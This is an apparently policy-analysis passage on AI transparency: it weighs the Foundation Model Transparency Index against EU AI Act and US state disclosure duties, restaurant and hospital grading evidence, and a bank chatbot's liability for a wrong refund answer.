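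Disclosure can also hide information. An organisation that has to share its records can print them all and leave investigators to search hundreds of reams of paper. A 319-page system card could bury an important result in the same way, even unintentionally. Individuals like the customer often have to find the information, understand it and decide what to do about it. Documents also go out of date, because they describe a system at one moment while the bank's model, instructions and help pages keep changing.

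Ananny and Crawford borrow the political scientist Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft accountability, where an organisation has to answer for its actions, and hard accountability, where someone can also punish it or demand compensation. The FMTI does not provide even soft accountability, because companies can ignore its questions.

They propose examining the whole system, including the people who run it, instead of only one part. An FMTI score covers only the developer, but for the refund answer this approach would mean examining the bank's instructions, the staff who maintain the help pages and the manager who approved the chatbot, as well as the developer's model.

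*Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience. The bank's purchasing department could be one, if its staff can interpret a system card and the bank can switch suppliers. The customer is in a much weaker position to act as one.

The index team accepts much of this. In passages that EleutherAI quotes from the first FMTI paper, the team acknowledges that transparency is not the same as responsibility, and that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or a government pressures them. It replies that transparency is a precondition, because auditors, outside experts and affected communities can do more if they have information. Wan and colleagues likewise call transparency necessary for governing AI companies and reducing the harm they cause.

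The reply is convincing for researchers and journalists, who have no other way to get the information. It is less convincing as a general rule, because an inspector with legal powers can examine a company's private records and punish it without making those records public.

### Duties to document and duties to explain

The European Union's AI Act creates both kinds of duty. Its rules for general-purpose models, roughly what the FMTI calls foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request, and give other documents to companies that build products on the model, such as the bank. They must also publish a summary of their training data, using the AI Office's template. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's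 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. The customer can read the training-data summary but has no right to the documents the bank receives.

The AI Office meets all four conditions for accountability much better than the FMTI does. It can demand documents, compare them with the Act's requirements and evaluate a model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying misleading information is one of the grounds for a fine.

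The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office similar powers over certain AI systems, including chatbots that a developer builds on its own model. The office can inspect the company and, if it refuses to cooperate, charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office must also publish its decisions and name the company.

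The bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, so a national authority would normally oversee it instead. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026, it could name only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of a contact point for such matters: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Customers elsewhere could have had trouble finding out whom to ask.

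Some duties apply to a chatbot regardless of how risky it is. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that Article 50 of the Act, on transparency towards users, has applied since 2 August 2026. The article requires a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI system unless that is obvious. This disclosure would have warned the customer that she was talking to a machine, but not that its answer was wrong.

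Article 86 contains the Act's main right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on the developer, and that it applies even if a person made the final decision.

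The customer can't use this right for her refund, because a chatbot that answers questions about fees is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems. She could use it if the bank refused her a loan based on an AI credit assessment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists such assessments among the high-risk uses.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because it is not among the exceptions listed in the amended timetable in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the right it grants probably has little practical effect until 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify credit assessment as high-risk begin to apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2030 for systems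 meant for public authorities. If a bank keeps an old credit system, its customers might therefore never gain the right.

Article 86 does not set a minimum faithfulness score or name a test for the explanation. A false explanation would presumably breach the article, but a regulator would need some other way to detect one.

The main US state laws on advanced AI deal with documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and manage serious risks, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These developers must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

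New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

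| Law | What it requires | Type of duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a public training-data summary | Document | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for older models) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Notice | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for certain high-risk decisions | Explanation | 2 August 2026, probably with little effect until 2 December 2027 |
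| California SB 53 | Safety framework and incident reports | Document | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Document | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Check on the developer | 2028 for audits |

None of these laws uses a transparency or explainability score. Thresholds such as New York's $500 million determine which companies a law covers, not whether they have disclosed enough. Leaving scores out is sensible because they depend so much on who does the scoring and which questions the scorers ask. A court can decide whether a company published a framework or reported an incident within 72 hours, but it would struggle to decide whether the company deserved a score of 59 or 61.

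The FMTI's largest gap is that it doesn't check whether disclosures are true, and the Illinois audits come closest to filling it. Nobody yet knows how well the audits will work. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework might approve a company that faithfully follows a weak one.

### How companies reacted to the index

Rishi Bommasani, who leads the FMTI, hoped that the first scores would motivate companies to disclose more and help policymakers write better rules, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Fourteen companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but only seven did so in 2025, and all seven had taken part before.

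Companies gave the index team different reasons for declining. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

The fall from 14 participating companies to 7 may exaggerate the loss of goodwill. Aleph Alpha, for example, took part in 2024 but later changed its business model, and Wan and colleagues do not list it among the companies that declined. Anthropic did not write a report in 2025 but discussed its scores extensively with the index's team. Still, a voluntary index that loses half its participants can't be the main way to hold an industry to account.

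Companies that engaged with the team often explained why they would not answer. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information on 33, and Google did so on 30. Google also gave more specific reasons for some refusals, arguing for instance that computing figures, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods.

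When a developer withholds information, giving a reason is better than silence because others can examine the reason. IBM and Writer both publish how much computing power they used, so not every developer needs to keep this secret, though secrecy may matter more to one that competes to build the most powerful model.

The index also made new information public. Wang and colleagues had earlier examined 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would take certain security measures. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were protecting their model weights. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of the 13 companies disclosed such measures, in some cases in response to the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but anyone who wants to check those promises now has more information.

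Information about how companies build their models depends especially on their cooperation. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Some of the upstream information may have been public, though hard to find. But nobody could have worked out from IBM's website how it divided the $10 million it spent on a model: $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on choosing training settings, the final training run and later training.

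Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies mainly want to avoid embarrassment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They may have had a reason to avoid last place but little reason to aim for first. Similar products and legal advice might also have led the five companies to finish close together, even if they never considered the index.

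### Improvement or writing to the checklist

EleutherAI argues that the FMTI is a clear case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An index might work well at first because generally open companies also satisfy many of its indicators. Once companies try to raise their scores, they have a reason to start with the points that are easiest to earn.

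The FMTI gives one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for disclosing how far a model's test questions overlap with its training data. An employee could probably draw the chart in an afternoon, but measuring the overlap requires searching an enormous amount of text. Three companies published the chart, and none adequately disclosed the overlap, including IBM, which scored 95 points. Goodhart's law would predict this result, but companies might have made the same choices without an index, since a high overlap would make their test results look less impressive.

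IBM's score rose by 31 points in 2025, when the index team first gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator. Almost every IBM disclosure copied the format of these examples. Though IBM was clearly writing to the checklist, its answers could still be informative. A common format makes companies easier to compare, and IBM was the only one to name the sources of its licensed data. The examples alone can't explain IBM's rise, because all seven companies that wrote reports received them and five of those companies scored lower than the year before.

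A neat format can still distract readers from a weakness. Under risk evaluation, IBM listed results for seven kinds of harm, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is better). The results Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the index scored IBM on Granite 3.3. The older results may be a fair guide to the newer model, but readers would have to notice the version difference before they could question this.

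Companies can also earn points without supplying the requested information. The 2025 rules generally award a point to a developer that doesn't have the information but names the company that does. This is fair to the developer, and regulators learn whom to ask next. But it means a developer can raise its score by naming its cloud provider even though its electricity use remains unknown.

Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, yet both explained that they lack information from their business customers about how much people use their models and for what. A reader who saw Writer's 100% would probably expect detailed figures, but no company in the index published them.

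A more serious charge is transparency-washing, which means using a show of openness to distract people from a company's conduct or power. EleutherAI objects that the first FMTI gave companies a rubric for this by pointing out that they could reach 82 points by copying what at least one other company already did. But because at least one company already met each of those 82 indicators, the figure also makes it harder for other companies to claim that disclosure is impossible.

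There is no direct evidence that a company has used its FMTI score to avoid scrutiny. The best safeguard against such transparency washing is to look at the individual disclosures. A promise to take safety seriously could easily be washing, but this is unlikely for a disclosure that exposes the company to criticism, such as a named data source that turns out to contain pirated books.

The FMTI and EU law have also influenced each other. Bommasani was one of the 13 experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The index team aligned its 2025 indicators with the categories in the AI Office's training-data template.

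This saves companies work because they can use the same facts for the index and the law. But it also means that agreement between the two is not independent evidence that either covers the right topics. Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to raise future FMTI scores. If it does, the increase will be due to the law rather than the ranking, and scores may rise fastest on the topics the law covers.

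Signing the code is weak evidence of openness. Companies that signed at least part of it averaged 11 points more in the 2025 index than those that did not, but the gap falls to 4 points without IBM. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, signed the whole code and scored 18. The code was published midway through the scoring, so it could hardly have affected the results.

### Restaurant grades and hospital report cards

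Governments have graded other industries for decades, and researchers have measured what happened to the public as well as to the grades. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to post where customers could see them. Inspectors already scored each kitchen out of 100, and a score of 90 or more now earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, and hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. Inspection scores rose, customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a leading example of successful disclosure.

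A later study did not support the health benefit. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more data on hospital admissions and reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would probably have fallen without grading. Other southern California counties had the same apparent improvement without changing how they graded restaurants.

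Grades can also become uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York, a restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one, and grading had diverted inspectors' time from serious hazards to disputes over grades.

The evidence on hospital report cards is more worrying. Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which had no such report cards.

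Publishing death rates can also give surgeons a reason to avoid very sick patients. The adjustment covers only the conditions in a patient's records, and a surgeon may see dangers that the records leave out. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this using national records of elderly heart patients, comparing New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards, with other states. It followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, not just those who had surgery, so hospitals could not improve the results by refusing them surgery. In the states with report cards, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes.

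In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often have good reasons for their decisions that outsiders can't follow. If they have to justify themselves in public, they may invent a more acceptable reason, or act only on reasons the public will accept. A surgeon might turn down a risky operation that was the patient's best chance. Similarly, an AI developer might drop a revealing but hard-to-explain safety test and run a familiar benchmark instead.

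The comparison between restaurant grades and AI transparency scores is imperfect. Los Angeles inspectors entered the kitchens, while the FMTI's scorers mostly read what companies wrote, so AI developers can more easily raise their scores without changing anything else. Restaurants also could not refuse a grade, and customers saw it just before deciding where to eat, whereas few people check an index before using a bank's chatbot.

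The main lesson for AI is to measure outcomes separately from scores. Higher restaurant inspection scores in Los Angeles did not by themselves show that fewer people got ill. A rise in Foundation Model Transparency Index scores would show that companies had met more of the index's indicators, but not that chatbots misled fewer customers. Researchers could look for that effect by comparing error rates or complaints before and after a disclosure law takes effect, using companies the law doesn't cover as a comparison group.

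The hospital studies also suggest checking what a score leaves out. Each FMTI company chooses its flagship model in consultation with the index team, so a developer could document that model well and neglect its others. An evaluator could guard against this much as Dranove and colleagues did, by examining every model the company sells, or a random sample of them.

### Explanations as evidence in a dispute

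The bank's customer may not need an explanation to win her case. She has to show that the chatbot promised a refund, that she cancelled because of that promise and that she lost 30 euros. A transcript and a bank statement would cover most of this.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer without needing to know why the chatbot had given it. The chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy page, which the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. The passenger had a screenshot of the chat, and the tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

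The chat took place in November 2022, so the chatbot was probably simpler than today's. A tribunal elsewhere might also decide differently. But the case shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for a chatbot's output without a faithful explanation of it, and any transparency score the airline had would have been irrelevant to the decision.

The cause of the chatbot's error matters more if the bank pays the customer and then tries to recover the money from the developer. The bank might argue that its help pages were correct and the model misread them. The developer might reply that the bank had left an old page in the search index. The chatbot's own explanation, that section 4 allows refunds, would be poor evidence for either side because it may not reflect how the model produced its answer. Companies can also design systems to give misleading explanations.

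A high faithfulness score would not settle the dispute between the developer and the bank. Existing metrics often give the same explanation conflicting scores, and none has a known error rate for disputes like this one. Each side could choose a metric that favoured its own account.

Records from the time of the conversation would be much more useful. If the bank had kept the pages the search fetched, the system prompt and the exact model version, an independent expert could ask the question again several hundred times, with and without the old page. If the false promise nearly disappeared without the page, the bank would have a weak claim against the developer. If the promise appeared just as often, the page was probably not the cause, and the expert could test the bank's instructions and the customer's wording next.

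This works only while the same model is available, and developers regularly retire old versions. The bank could require the developer by contract to keep each version available for as long as customers can bring complaints.
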